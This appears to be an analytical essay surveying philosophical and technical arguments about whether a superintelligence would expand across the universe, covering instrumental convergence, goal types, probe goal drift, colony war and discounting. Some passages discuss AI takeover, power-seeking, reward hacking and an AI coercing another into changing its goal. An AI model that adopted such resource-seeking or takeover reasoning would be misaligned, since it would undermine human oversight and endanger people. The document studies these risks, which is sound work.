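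The remaining bias, towards choices that allow more choices later, gives expansion the most support. Suppose Sia will see ten prizes, one a day, and the game ends when it takes one. The first prize has only a one in ten chance of being Sia's favourite, so Sia will probably wait on the first day. An agent with a thousand star systems would presumably have more decisions to make later than an agent with only one.

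A bias towards having more choices is different from a bias towards survival or power. Gallow imagines that an agent, Sia, can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one in six chance of dying. If Sia survives, it gets the same choice again. Playing leads to more possible choices, so Sia will probably play. An agent that stays on one planet but reconsiders every year whether to leave also has plenty of choices ahead of it.

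Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, better technology or more resources. He also warns against reading too much into the biases he does find. Someone who picks a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, because people like round numbers, but is very unlikely to pick either.

This tells us less about a real superintelligence if its desires would not resemble a random draw. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that both sides pay more attention to the goals AI systems are likely to develop, since human intentions, training methods and technical limits will probably constrain those goals.

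The draw also gives almost no weight to the goals that people who predict expansion usually have in mind. An agent that wants as many decimals of pi as possible scores a history with two trillion of them above a history with one trillion. If each score is drawn independently, a pattern like that will almost never appear across many histories. The draw is a fair test of the claim that we can predict expansion without knowing anything about the agent's goal. But training often rewards a system for getting more of something. Bales and colleagues describe a system that was rewarded for points in a boat-racing game and learned to steer in circles that kept earning points instead of winning the race. A superintelligence with a goal of that kind might have a use for extra stars, though we would be inferring this from its goal and not from its intelligence.

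### More than enough

Even if some resources would help an agent achieve its goal, a galaxy may not. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin approaches this by asking what it takes for an action to promote a goal.

The usual answer is that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but we then have to say what we are comparing it with. We can't always compare it with doing nothing, because sometimes doing nothing is what promotes the goal. Suppose a job applicant will get the post only if he does nothing more after applying. Doing nothing promotes his goal, but it can't be more likely to succeed than itself. Sharadin solves the problem by always comparing an action with a specific alternative. In this case, doing nothing promotes the applicant's goal compared with sending an email.

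The choice of comparison can make a harmless claim sound alarming. A man called Brett is more likely to get almost anything he wants if he eats people than if he eats poison. This is a reason to avoid Brett only if those are likely to be his only choices.

Sharadin thinks the argument for instrumental convergence works in a similar way. Acquiring vast resources rather than none would help with almost any goal, but a superintelligence would be much more likely to face a choice between vast resources and moderate ones, and which is better depends on its goal. One dollar is as good as a million to someone who wants to buy a stick of gum right now, and a fortune would get in the way of someone who wants to be middle class.

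Spare resources can help an agent only if they arrive in time. This limits a possible reply from Bostrom, that an agent can always use them to become slightly more certain of success.

Sharadin also considers another account, on which an action promotes a goal by making the world more like the agent wants it to be. An agent that wants to count all the sand on a beach is closer to its goal when it has counted 99 percent of the grains than when it has counted half. Owning another star doesn't bring it any closer unless its goal involves owning stars. This account seems too strict to settle the matter by itself. Buying a train ticket doesn't bring a woman any closer to her sister, but it is obviously a sensible step towards visiting her. As Sharadin acknowledges, supporters usually combine this account with one based on probability. That again raises the question of what to compare.

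The hardest cases for his argument are open-ended goals such as calculating decimals of pi, because more resources always seem to help with them. He replies that nobody has shown that most superintelligences would have such goals, and that having resources is different from pursuing them. He would happily own many millions of dollars but would rather not spend his life trying to get them. Pursuing vast resources is harder than pursuing moderate ones, and it can fail in worse ways.

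This last point is less persuasive against self-copying probes, because they would do nearly all the pursuing themselves after the first launch. Sharadin suspects that any reasons to acquire extreme resources would be very weak, but even a weak reason is enough for Bostrom's argument if a probe takes almost no effort or resources from the agent. The disagreement is then over whether the effort, resources and risk would be that low by the agent's own standards.

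### Machines that stop short of maximising

The arguments so far mostly treat a superintelligence as an agent that consistently does whatever best serves its desires. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) doubts that useful machines have to be like this.

A utility maximiser always takes the action it expects to score highest on its utility function, so the usual argument for collecting resources applies in full for many goals. No physical system could do all the necessary calculations, so real machines can only approximate a maximiser, some much more closely than others. Grace uses the term "pseudo-agents" for machines that push towards a goal without being maximisers.

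Her example is a thermostat. An ordinary one switches the heating on and off, and a more capable one might also open the windows. A thermostat close to a true maximiser would upgrade the house, buy research and build a mining empire, all to keep the room at 68 degrees. Many useful machines could be closer to the ordinary thermostat. A robot could tidy a house reliably by following a huge set of rules about what to do in each situation. It wouldn't look for new ways to keep the house tidy, such as mining Mars for materials to build more shelves.

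If maximisers cause serious damage whenever their goals are slightly wrong, companies have a reason to prefer less single-minded AI. Grace notes that employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in ways nobody foresaw. An AI could plan Walmart's business and forecast its sales without trying to use the rest of the universe to increase Walmart's profits.

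However, a system with inconsistent preferences sometimes works against itself, so it may have a reason to become more consistent and more like a maximiser. Grace thinks we would need evidence about how strong this pressure towards consistency is and how quickly it acts. An attempt to become consistent can also fail. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. If it notices that its view of oranges and pears keeps changing and decides to value them equally, its preferences will still be circular.

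Expansion also requires a system that cares about the distant future, and developers may have little reason to train one, since people often plan years ahead but rarely a century ahead. Grace concedes that training for short-term goals might still produce long-term ones.

Her argument applies more clearly to the machines companies might choose to sell than to every machine they might end up building. Some developers want systems that pursue goals on their own. Bales and colleagues mention Auto-GPT, which gave ChatGPT internet access and other abilities, as an attempt to add the structure that goals require. Even if most advanced systems were pseudo-agents, a single maximiser could start to expand unless the others stopped it.

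### Would a superintelligence question its goal?

Great intelligence might even lead an agent to reconsider a goal that requires expansion. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in 2021 that the usual case for existential risk from AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. To escape human control, a machine would need general intelligence, meaning that it matched or exceeded people in every relevant ability. But the orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving whatever goals one has. They claim that a machine with general intelligence could also reason about ethics and about whether its goal was worth pursuing.

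Müller and Cannon imagine a superintelligent machine whose goal is to win at Go. People who worry about AI readily assume the machine would realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing everyone might improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why it would never also realise that killing everyone is bad, or that keeping a promise is better than breaking one. We could also ask why a machine that can work out how another star's energy would help it play Go would never consider whether winning at Go is a good enough reason to use that energy.

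In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Häggström (2021) accepts that a superintelligence could think about its final goal, though he isn't sure how often it would. He expects it to keep that goal in nearly all cases, because it would judge any alternative by its current goal. If an agent wants paperclips and considers caring about ecosystems instead, it will ask which choice leads to more paperclips, and will usually keep wanting paperclips.

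Häggström imagines an exception in which a more powerful AI can read the agent's source code and offers it a deal. If the agent changes its goal to preserving ecosystems, the other AI will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. If it refuses, the other AI will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. The agent changes its goal, because that leads to more paperclips.

Häggström points out that a more intelligent agent is less likely to believe false things. Whether this would lead it to believe that killing everyone is bad depends on what "bad" means. If it means "leads to fewer wins at Go", a very intelligent Go player would know that killing everyone is not bad when the number of wins stays the same. If it means "reduces the balance of pleasure over suffering", the machine might agree that killing everyone is bad but not care. Similarly, people who learn that their sex drive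 evolved because it led to offspring go on using contraception.

Bales and colleagues add that some people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without the self-examination that Müller and Cannon expect. If general intelligence and dangerous goals often go together in people, we need a reason to think they wouldn't in machines.

Häggström allows that Müller and Cannon could still be right if three disputed philosophical claims were true: objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and any such agent that knows them must act on them. He doubts all of this, but he admits that his argument is partly circular. It assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal such as making paperclips, which would be false if every sufficiently intelligent agent eventually had to adopt the true morality. He also credits the researcher Stuart Armstrong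 with an intermediate possibility, in which intelligent agents that revise their goals could settle on a limited set of final goals, more than one but far fewer than the orthogonality thesis allows.

Even a superintelligence that discovered the true morality and obeyed it might still spread through the universe. Häggström recalls Bostrom's discussion of the case in which that morality is hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that we should produce the greatest possible balance of pleasure over suffering. The superintelligence would then have a moral reason to turn as much matter as it could into whatever arrangement of it feels the most pleasure, and human brains would be a very inefficient use of that matter. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which the superintelligence would use almost all of the accessible universe for this project and leave the Milky Way to humanity.

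## Reasons a superintelligence might have to stay small or wait

A superintelligence could know that extra galaxies would serve its goal and still decide not to send a probe. Clemmensen thought that distance and delay would deter it. Later writers have suggested that its probes might turn against it, that its colonies might go to war, that an older power might object, or that it might gain more by waiting.

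### Copies that change

A superintelligence can fix a fault in a nearby computer within a second. If the fault is in a probe in Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, news of it takes two and a half million years to arrive, and the correction takes just as long to get back. By then the faulty probe could have built many generations of copies.

If every probe launches two copies, the thirty-second generation contains a little over four billion probes. If each has the same independent chance *p* of coming out with a changed goal, the expected number of changed probes is 4 billion × *p*. A failure rate of one in a million gives about four thousand. At a rate of 1 in 4 billion, the expected number is one, and there is about a 63 percent chance that at least one probe has a changed goal. Reducing that chance to 1 percent requires a rate of roughly 1 in 400 billion. A changed probe also passes the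 change on to its copies, so one that changes in the tenth generation could have about four million descendants in the thirty-second.

Many failures would do the original agent little harm. A probe that breaks down wastes the material it was made of. A probe that makes staples instead of paperclips takes a star system that the agent wouldn't have had if it had stayed at home. Failed copies make expansion a mistake only if they leave the agent worse off than if it had never expanded, perhaps by coming back to attack it or by producing something it hates.

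An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible might accept a few thousand rebel systems in exchange for four billion loyal ones. That trade is worse for an agent that only wants to protect one planet, because it has much less to gain and a single rebel lineage of probes could destroy everything it cares about. According to Bostrom's resource argument, even this agent should expand, because it could use the extra matter for defences. But if its own probes are the most likely attackers, expanding creates part of the danger it needs to defend against.

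In a footnote to his 2012 paper, Bostrom wrote that a singleton unsure it will remain stable might choose not to develop technologies that could threaten its stability or make a breakup more destructive. His example is a world government that avoids technologies useful to rebels, even if they also have good uses. He expects a singleton to perfect von Neumann probes, but they would seem to be one of these technologies, since rebels could use them to build an army from an asteroid.

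The economist Joshua Gans built a model of a similar problem. Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, asks whether an AI that wants paperclips would create a more powerful AI to help it. He imagines a "jungle" economy in which anyone can take everything from anyone weaker, and the paperclip AI starts with no power at all. He assumes that it can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power takes an AI that specialises in gaining power. Switching on a new AI creates a control problem if three conditions hold:

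- The new AI has different interests from its creator.
- It wants more resources than its creator and everyone no stronger than its creator hold between them.
- It is more powerful than its creator.

Gans proves that a paperclip AI would face the same problem with an AI that specialises in gaining power as people would face with a powerful paperclip AI. The specialist would use the resources it seized to gain more power, leaving the paperclip AI with no paperclips when it could have had some. The paperclip AI therefore never switches on such a specialist. It does switch on AIs that specialise in research, because they can't take its resources.

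Gans acknowledges that his argument depends heavily on the assumption that self-improvement requires separate agents. If an AI could improve itself directly while committing itself to its original goal, it could seize everything after all. He also considers whether the paperclip AI could give its offspring the goal of handing over resources, but he doubts this would work, because an offspring that saw any chance of being needed again would refuse to switch itself off and might keep gathering power.

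The model isn't about space. A probe that carries its maker's goal doesn't meet the first condition for a control problem, so the model gives an agent a reason to stay at home only if that goal changes along the way. Whether it changes depends largely on how accurately the probes can copy themselves.

Probes could copy their instructions very accurately. Suppose the instructions take up a trillion bits, and each bit has a one in a million chance of flipping before the next copying. A single copy would pick up about a million errors. If the probe carries seven copies and takes a majority vote on every bit, a bit comes out wrong only when at least four copies of it have flipped. The chance of even one error in the result is then about 1 in 29 billion, assuming the flips are independent. With five copies, the chance would be about 1 in 100,000, which is far too high for four billion probes.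 Practical error-correcting codes use much less duplication.

*Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* compares such codes with kill switches that cut off supplies the machines need, and concludes that only the codes would suit an interstellar probe. As a further safeguard, *To evolve or not to evolve* proposes fixing the weights of self-copying machines' neural networks so that the machines can't learn while they work.

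Error-correcting codes protect a probe's instructions but not the machinery that carries them out. A worn tool can make a slightly crooked arm, which then makes a worse tool. *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* (2026) recommends measurement, feedback and testing for such physical errors. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, argues that errors can grow out of control in any self-replicating system whose parts have limited accuracy. However, probes that broke down this way would stop spreading, so their maker would have little to fear from them.

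Learning is a harder problem, because a code can ensure that a mind starts with the right goal but can't stop it from reaching new conclusions after a million years of experience. A probe that can't learn avoids this risk but copes badly with dangers nobody foresaw. A cautious superintelligence might send simple probes of fixed design to claim matter and wait for instructions. It would probably lose some of them to dangers that a cleverer machine could have survived.

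### War between colonies

Phil Torres, who writes about existential risk, argues that colonies could become enemies even if all of them wanted peace. In *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (Nautilus, 2018), Torres predicts that settlers on different worlds will evolve, modify their bodies and brains, and develop their own languages, religions and governments. They may eventually be unable to understand one another's intentions, and some may doubt that the others are conscious.

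A colony that can't tell what its neighbour intends will build defences. The neighbour may mistake them for preparations to attack and arm itself. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma. On Earth, a government can stop this escalation by enforcing the law on both sides, but a cosmic police force would arrive too late. Travelling from Earth at a quarter of the speed of light, it would need about eighty years to reach Gliese 581 d, a planet that is nearby by galactic standards.

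Torres doesn't expect deterrence to work either. A colony can't threaten retaliation if it can't tell which of a billion others attacked it, or if the first attack might destroy it. Without deterrence, its neighbours might strike first out of fear. *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) quotes Torres's conclusion that "every second of delayed colonization" is "immensely desirable".

The astronomer Milan Ćirković rejects nearly all of this. In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2018), he traces aggression, territoriality and favouritism towards kin to natural selection, and expects minds that have moved beyond biological evolution to lose these traits. But two agents could fight over a star without feeling any aggression, if they wanted to use it for different purposes. Ćirković grants that differing goals can cause conflict, but thinks pessimists have to show that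 differing goals would often lead to war.

His better argument is that attackers in such a war would have to bring everything across light-years, while defenders could draw on a whole planetary system and destroy anything worth stealing before they lost. Even if settlers had taken 99 percent of the galaxy, raiders could find undefended stars elsewhere. He also dismisses weapons that could destroy a galaxy, because scattering the Milky Way's stars would take as much energy as converting more than 3,000 suns entirely into energy.

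A colony's threat to destroy its own resources would deter thieves, but the attackers Torres describes fear their neighbours and may not want to take anything from them. A colony that wrecked its own industry would make itself less of a threat, which is what such an attacker wants. Defenders would still have their other advantages, since even a frightened attacker has to cross the distance between them.

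Ćirković accuses Torres of treating all distances alike. Messages take minutes or hours to cross the Solar System, a trivial delay. They take years or decades to reach nearby stars, which is comparable to communication delays in ancient empires. Only delays of thousands of years or more would have some of the effects Torres describes. A superintelligence worried about losing control could therefore settle the nearest stars and stop there.

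A singleton that sent out exact copies of itself would also begin without the differences in biology and religion that start Torres's spiral. The copies would be most likely to come into conflict if they learned different things and developed different goals.

The article in Nautilus assumes that no alien species can colonise the universe. Ćirković thinks this leaves out one of the main dangers of staying at home. If spacefaring powers are as warlike as Torres fears, an Earth that refuses to expand will be an easy target for the first to arrive. If they are peaceful, humanity might survive in a kind of nature reserve while others own everything around it.

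### Older powers

A newly built superintelligence might not know whether it had such neighbours. It could hurry to claim stars before they did, or hold back its probes in case they attracted the attention of something stronger.

A superintelligence would also have to consider that it might be living in a simulation. If advanced civilisations run many simulations of histories like ours, simulated minds may greatly outnumber unsimulated ones. Suppose the simulator fills in the details of a star only when a probe arrives. Each colony would then use more of the simulator's computing power, and the simulator might end the simulation if the empire grew too large. But a simulator who wanted to study how civilisations expand might switch off one that stayed at home. Without evidence about the simulator's motives, the superintelligence can't tell whether expanding or staying at home is safer.

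The possibility of being in a simulation gives a superintelligence little reason to hold back if it thinks the simulator wouldn't react to whether it expands. Even if it were 90 percent sure that the stars are worthless scenery, the remaining 10 percent could justify sending a probe that takes almost none of its resources.

In the draft paper *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) treats simulators as one of several kinds of older power. He uses "cosmic host" to mean the being or group of beings whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. The host might include civilisations elsewhere in an infinite universe, inhabitants of other universes, or gods. Bostrom thinks that a cosmic host probably exists, because there are several independent ways it could, and that its members may share norms.

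Bostrom argues that even if much of the host can never reach us, it could still influence an agent by controlling things the agent cares about. An agent might, for example, want paperclips to exist even in regions it can never visit. A distant civilisation could decide to make some there only if it predicts that agents of this kind leave part of their own region to others. The agent then has a reason to leave some stars alone if it expects the civilisation to predict its choice correctly, even though the two never exchange a message.

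An agent could also have moral reasons to respect the host's norms. Bostrom compares the agent to a train passenger whose companions in a sleeping compartment all want the window open. The passenger may have a moral reason to leave it open, even if he is strong enough to close it. The host might also know more about morality than we do, as it presumably does about most other subjects.

In the extreme case, a superintelligence that fully shared the host's aims would shut itself down if it concluded that the host would prefer it not to exist. Bostrom also suggests that the host may prefer newcomers with "resource-satiable" goals, meaning goals that a moderate amount of resources can largely satisfy. He thinks human values are like this, since we would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 percent chance of a hundred.

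*What can we say about the cosmic host* objects that the idea relies on poorly supported assumptions about what superintelligences would want, whether aliens expand, and whether such different minds would come to think alike. Even if a host exists, we don't know that it would oppose expansion. Bostrom mentions that it might let each newcomer use a certain share of the resources within reach. Or it might want newcomers to claim empty regions before someone quarrelsome does.

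An agent that was unsure of the norms would have some reason to avoid steps it couldn't undo, such as launching self-copying probes it couldn't recall. It could first spend a century looking for evidence, a negligible delay on an astronomical timescale. It could also send probes to secure distant stars and leave the stars untouched until it knew more, though this would still be a mistake if the host objected to the probes themselves.

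### Waiting for a colder universe

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, suggest a reason to wait for hundreds of billions of years. Their aestivation hypothesis is named after the way some animals sleep through a hot summer. They propose it to explain why we see no aliens, but the same physics would apply to a superintelligence from Earth.

It begins with the physicist Rolf Landauer's result that erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy:

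*E* = *kT* ln 2

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, and *T* is the temperature of the surroundings that absorb the waste heat. A computer can avoid most of this energy use by working reversibly, which means keeping enough information to run each step backwards. But errors still occur, and correcting them eventually requires erasing bits. With a fixed store of energy, an agent can correct more errors, and so compute more, in colder surroundings.

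The background radiation from the early universe is now about 3 kelvin, or 3 degrees above absolute zero, and it cools as the universe expands. In about 1.4 trillion years it will fall below roughly 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, but radiation from the horizon of an accelerating universe will keep the surroundings from getting any colder than that. A joule of energy could then erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can now. By this estimate, the mass of the Earth could power more computing in that era than the whole observable universe could today.

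In practice the gain would be smaller, partly because computers heat themselves. Sandberg and colleagues describe a more realistic civilisation that spans a supercluster, a vast group of galaxies. It would run at 10⁻⁸ kelvin, which the background reaches in about 270 billion years, and use about as much power as a large power station. An agent that could pause its own mind wouldn't experience the wait.

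While it slept, it would need guards to stop latecomers from taking or wasting its matter. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that the guards might ban anyone from launching self-copying probes for large-scale colonisation. If an older civilisation is already asleep in our part of the universe, a superintelligence from Earth could face such a ban.

Hanson and two physicists, Charles Bennett and Jess Riedel, dispute the thermodynamics in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019). They argue that an agent doesn't have to release its waste into the background radiation. Erasing a bit moves entropy, or disorder, out of the computer's memory, and anything that isn't already as disordered as its energy allows can absorb it. This spare capacity is called negentropy, and one bit of it can erase one bit of error, however warm the background is.

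Suppose an agent has a hot rock and a cold rock. Heat flowing between them can drive an engine, which clears the computer's memory by moving its disorder into the cold rock. This works until both rocks are the same temperature. If the rocks start with entropy *S* and can reach a maximum of *S*ₘₐₓ, the agent can erase at most

(*S*ₘₐₓ − *S*) / ln 2 bits,

with entropy measured in units that make *k* equal to 1. The temperature of the background radiation doesn't appear in this formula, so as long as the rocks keep their temperature difference, the agent gains nothing by waiting.

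Bennett and colleagues can reproduce the benefit of waiting if they assume that the agent's energy store can do a lot of work but absorb almost no disorder. They think this assumption poorly describes the real universe, which is full of things at different temperatures. Waiting would start to help only after the agent controlled all the matter it could reach and had used up every temperature difference.

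Even then, the agent could build an insulated box around some of the background radiation. The radiation would be colder than the agent's exhausted stores, so heat flowing into the box could power more erasures. It could repeat this as long as it found matter for more boxes, even inert matter. The cooling of the universe therefore gives it an extra reason to take matter that would otherwise be useless. Bennett and colleagues warn that their model is crude, and that a finite supply of background radiation might invalidate both their argument and the one they criticise.

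Both accounts favour taking control of matter early, although they disagree about when to use it. Sandberg and colleagues describe a civilisation that expands first and sleeps afterwards. They estimate that cosmic expansion will completely separate our local group of galaxies from the Virgo supercluster in about 100 billion years, long before the universe is at its coldest. An agent that stayed at home until the coldest period would find almost everything else out of reach.

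That might not matter to an agent with a bounded goal. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that some civilisations might wait at home because a local supply of matter would eventually be enough for them. They consider this risky because an expanding civilisation could arrive in the meantime.

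## Which goals would make expansion worthwhile

Acquiring another star would always help with some goals and never with others, but most of the disagreement is about goals in between. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power helps with a wide range of final goals. But he doubts that we can predict much from it, partly because we can't always rank an agent's options by how much power they give it. To predict whether a superintelligence would expand, we need to know something about its goal.

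Suppose an agent controls *n* star systems and gives that situation a score *V*(*n*). It has reason to acquire one more if

*V*(*n* + 1) − *V*(*n*) > *c*

Here *c* is what the agent loses by acquiring the system, measured on the same scale as the score. Self-copying probes make *c* small, but it is not zero if a new colony could harm something the agent values.

### Six kinds of goal

| Kind of goal | Example | Score with *n* systems | What one more system adds |
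|---|---|---|---|
| Grows with resources | As many decimals of pi as possible | *n* | 1, however many it has |
| Bounded | A weather forecast that can approach perfection but not pass it | *n*/(*n* + 1) | 1/((*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)) |
| Good enough | A trillion decimals of pi | 1 if *n* is at least *k*, otherwise 0 | Nothing once it has *k* |
| About one place | Healthy forests on Earth | The chance that the place stays as the agent wants it | Any increase in that chance |
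| With a deadline | As many decimals as possible by the year 2200 | The number of systems it can use in time | Nothing if the system is too far away |
| With a limit on side effects | Decimals of pi, with a penalty *s* for disturbing a system | *n*(1 − *s*) | 1 − *s*, which is a loss if *s* is more than 1 |

An agent with a bounded goal can still take a large territory. With the formula in the table, an agent that has 1,000 systems gains about a millionth of its maximum score from the next one. If taking each system also lowers its score by a millionth of the maximum, it stops there. If the loss is a trillionth, it goes on to about a million systems, and if the loss is 10⁻²², it takes about a hundred billion, roughly a whole galaxy. The upper limit keeps the territory small only if the agent gets close to the limit early or loses a noticeable amount with each system.

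"Good enough" can describe either what the agent wants or how it makes decisions. Suppose it wants only a trillion decimals of pi but always picks the plan most likely to produce them. It may want spare computers and backups long after it has finished the calculation. If it instead accepts the first plan with at least a 99 percent chance of success, it has no reason to look for a better one. This rule makes expansion unnecessary but doesn't prevent it. A plan that sends probes to every star could also have a 99 percent chance of success, and the agent will carry it out if it thinks of that plan first.

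A deadline limits how far away a useful star can be. Suppose an agent cares only about what it will know in a hundred years. Its probes travel at half the speed of light, and their reports return at the speed of light. A star *d* light-years away takes 2*d* years to reach and *d* years to report from, so only stars within about 33 light-years are useful. That range contains a few hundred star systems, and the agent would have almost no time to use the furthest ones.

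Only a limit on side effects can turn the gain from a star into a loss. If an agent gains 1 point from using a star and loses 1.5 points for disturbing it, using a billion stars is a billion times worse than using one. But the limit has to cover the stars. If it covers only the Earth, the agent could still take everything else.

Protecting people on Earth would hardly slow such an agent. The essay *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that keeping humans alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month. The AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources that AIs could eventually reach because of this delay. Even an agent that wanted to prevent all change might expand, to stop other civilisations from altering their stars.

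### Thirty-two paperclips

Bostrom argues that even an agent with a very modest goal could acquire resources without limit. In a footnote, he imagines an agent that wants to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use extra resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specifications. Each check raises its expected score by less than the one before, but the agent keeps checking as long as no other action would raise the score more.

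The benefit of each extra check shrinks very quickly. Suppose the checks are independent and each one misses 1 percent of errors. If there is an error, the chance that five checks all miss it is 0.01⁵, or 1 in 10 billion. A sixth check can't improve the agent's chance of success by more than that. If complete success is worth 1 point, the agent won't run the sixth check if doing so would lose it more than a ten-billionth of a point.

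Bostrom allows for this, since he says the agent could continue "if there were no relevant cost". For an agent that cares only about paperclips, and not about energy or effort, a relevant cost would have to be some risk to the paperclips. If another inspection had a one in a billion chance of bending a paperclip unnoticed, the sixth check would do ten times more harm than good. Launching self-copying probes to collect resources for more checks is probably more dangerous to the paperclips than picking them up for another check.

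Engineers could also build a penalty into the goal. If the agent lost a millionth of a point for every check, it would stop after three, because a fourth could improve its chances by slightly less than a millionth. The penalty would have to be hard to avoid, because an agent that loses points only for its own checks might build a second machine to do the checking.

The argument for endless checking is stronger if the checks share a flaw. When a faulty camera shows 32 paperclips where there are 31, a thousand more photographs from the same camera won't help. The agent's doubt might then stay at one in a million, giving it reason to look for other kinds of evidence, perhaps by using more computing power to test whether its memory and senses were reliable. This could justify much more effort than five quick checks. But it would justify expansion only if another star allowed a test that the agent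 couldn't carry out at home.

### Guarding one planet

Bostrom's second example is an agent that cares only about a small region, such as its home planet. He says it could still use the rest of the universe to build computers that work out better ways of using the planet's resources, and to build stronger defences around the planet. He thinks this might continue indefinitely, even with steeply declining returns, because acquiring resources would keep getting easier.

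Distant computers are a weak reason to expand. Messages to and from Andromeda take so long that a computer there could help only with very slow problems, such as what to do when the Sun grows too hot. The agent could instead bring matter home and build computers from it, but moving matter takes energy, and there are only so many significant improvements to make on a single planet.

Defence gives the agent a better reason, because there is no obvious point at which it is safe enough. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, also part of the online material for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that wants only to paint a particular car red. It could use extra energy to make sure the car was red and build defences to stop anyone from ever painting it blue. They argue that an AI with even one thing to protect until the end of time would want to use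 the universe's resources to defend it against aliens who might arrive in millions of years. An alien power with a whole galaxy could presumably overwhelm a defender with one star, so the defender has reason to become as large as the largest attacker it can imagine.

As with probes whose goals change, though, the agent's own colonies might become the threat. Suppose there is a one in a million chance that aliens will destroy the planet, and a thousand fortified star systems would halve that chance. If the chance that one of those systems will eventually destroy the planet is more than one in two million, the agent is better off without them. Better technology may make outposts easier to build without making them less likely to turn against the agent, and every new outpost adds to the risk.

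### Impatient agents

Clemmensen thought that a very fast mind would find the rewards of star travel too distant to care about. Bostrom replies in another footnote that discounting the future need not make an agent stop expanding. He considers an agent that discounts exponentially, so a result loses the same percentage of its value for every year the agent has to wait. The speed of light prevents the agent's resources from growing exponentially, so gains in the far future are worth almost nothing to it today, but so are the resources it would spend to get them. If the agent could launch a probe in 100 million years, it would discount the resources used for the probe and the resources the probe would collect by the same factor, up to a constant.

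For long journeys, that constant factor is very important. Suppose the agent launches a probe *t* years from now at a cost of *C*. After a delay of *D* years the probe reaches a star, and everything the star will ever yield is worth *G* at that moment. If the discount rate is *r*, then from today's point of view

cost = *C* × *e*^(−*rt*)

gain = *G* × *e*^(−*r*(*t* + *D*))

The agent should launch if the gain is larger than the cost. Dividing both by *e*^(−*rt*) leaves

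*G* × *e*^(−*rD*) > *C*

The launch date *t* has disappeared, as Bostrom says it should, but the delay *D* remains because the agent spends resources on the probe before it gets anything back.

Suppose the agent discounts at 1 percent a year and its probes travel at half the speed of light. A probe reaches the nearest star in about eight and a half years, so the star keeps about 92 percent of its value. Reaching Andromeda takes five million years, which multiplies that galaxy's value by *e*^(−50,000), or about 10^(−21,715). The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so if the agent values a galaxy in proportion to its matter, Andromeda has too little matter to make up for the delay.

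The same agent could still fill the Milky Way. Each colony would send probes to stars a few light-years away, and each trip would be worthwhile on its own. A star is worth as much relative to a probe on the thousandth trip as on the first, because the agent discounts both by the same factor. If a star is worth 10²⁰ times as much as a probe, the agent will accept a delay of up to 4,600 years, which allows trips of about 2,300 light-years. It could reach Andromeda only by stopping at stray stars along the way, with no gap longer than 2,300 light-years.

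An agent that discounted at 1 percent every thousand years would instead multiply Andromeda's value by *e*^(−50), or about 2 × 10⁻²². If the whole galaxy were worth 10³⁰ times as much as the probe, its discounted value would still be about 200 million times the probe's, so launching would be well worthwhile.

If Clemmensen's very fast mind thinks a million times faster than a person and discounts at 1 percent for every year it experiences, its discount rate is 10,000 per calendar year. The nearest star is then worthless to it, and so is any project at home that takes more than a couple of days. If stars and year-long projects at home both return 10²⁰ times the resources put into them, the mind would develop its own star system and stop there, as Clemmensen expected, only if its rate were between about 5.4 and 46 per year. Even at the lowest of these rates, a result loses more than 99 percent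 of its value for each year of delay.

In his 1996 post to the extropian list, Bostrom also mentioned that superintelligences might be biased towards the near future, as people are. Psychologists often describe this human bias with a different formula, hyperbolic discounting, which divides a result's value by 1 plus a constant times the delay. With a constant of 0.01 a year, a five-million-year wait divides Andromeda's value by about 50,000, and a galaxy would still be worth far more than the resources needed to send a probe. We therefore need to know how an agent's impatience works to tell whether it would leave its galaxy. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* adds that most kinds of impatience would make an AI less interested in taking over the world, since much of the value might be gone by the time it succeeded.

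### One insatiable goal among many

Most of the agents in these examples have a single goal, but Yudkowsky and Soares predict a superintelligence with thousands of preferences. They argue that one insatiable preference is enough to make such an agent want the rest of the universe. They compare it to a diver who wants only enough oxygen to breathe but may always be glad to make the world a little better.

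Suppose an agent has many bounded preferences worth 1,000 points in total, and it has satisfied all of them at home. It also has a very weak preference for calculating digits of pi, and each star it uses for this adds a millionth of a point. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would add 100,000 points, so the agent should take the galaxy even if it is certain to lose everything else it values. In this case Yudkowsky and Soares are right, and one very weak preference determines what the agent does.

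The result changes if the agent's interest in pi grows more slowly. Suppose the agent gains one point each time its number of stars increases tenfold. This preference still has no upper limit, but 100 billion stars are worth only 11 points. If expansion has more than a 1.1 percent chance of destroying what the agent has at home, it should stay there. Whether expansion is worthwhile therefore depends more on how much the preference grows over the stars within reach than on whether it has an upper limit. For example, a preference that takes a billion galaxies to satisfy would lead to more expansion than this one, even though it has an upper limit.

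The argument also assumes that the agent adds its preferences together, so that enough of one thing can make up for the loss of another. Suppose it instead judges its situation by its least satisfied preference. It would then calculate decimals of pi only until its preference for them was as well satisfied as the others. More decimals after that would not improve its situation, because its judgment would depend on another preference.

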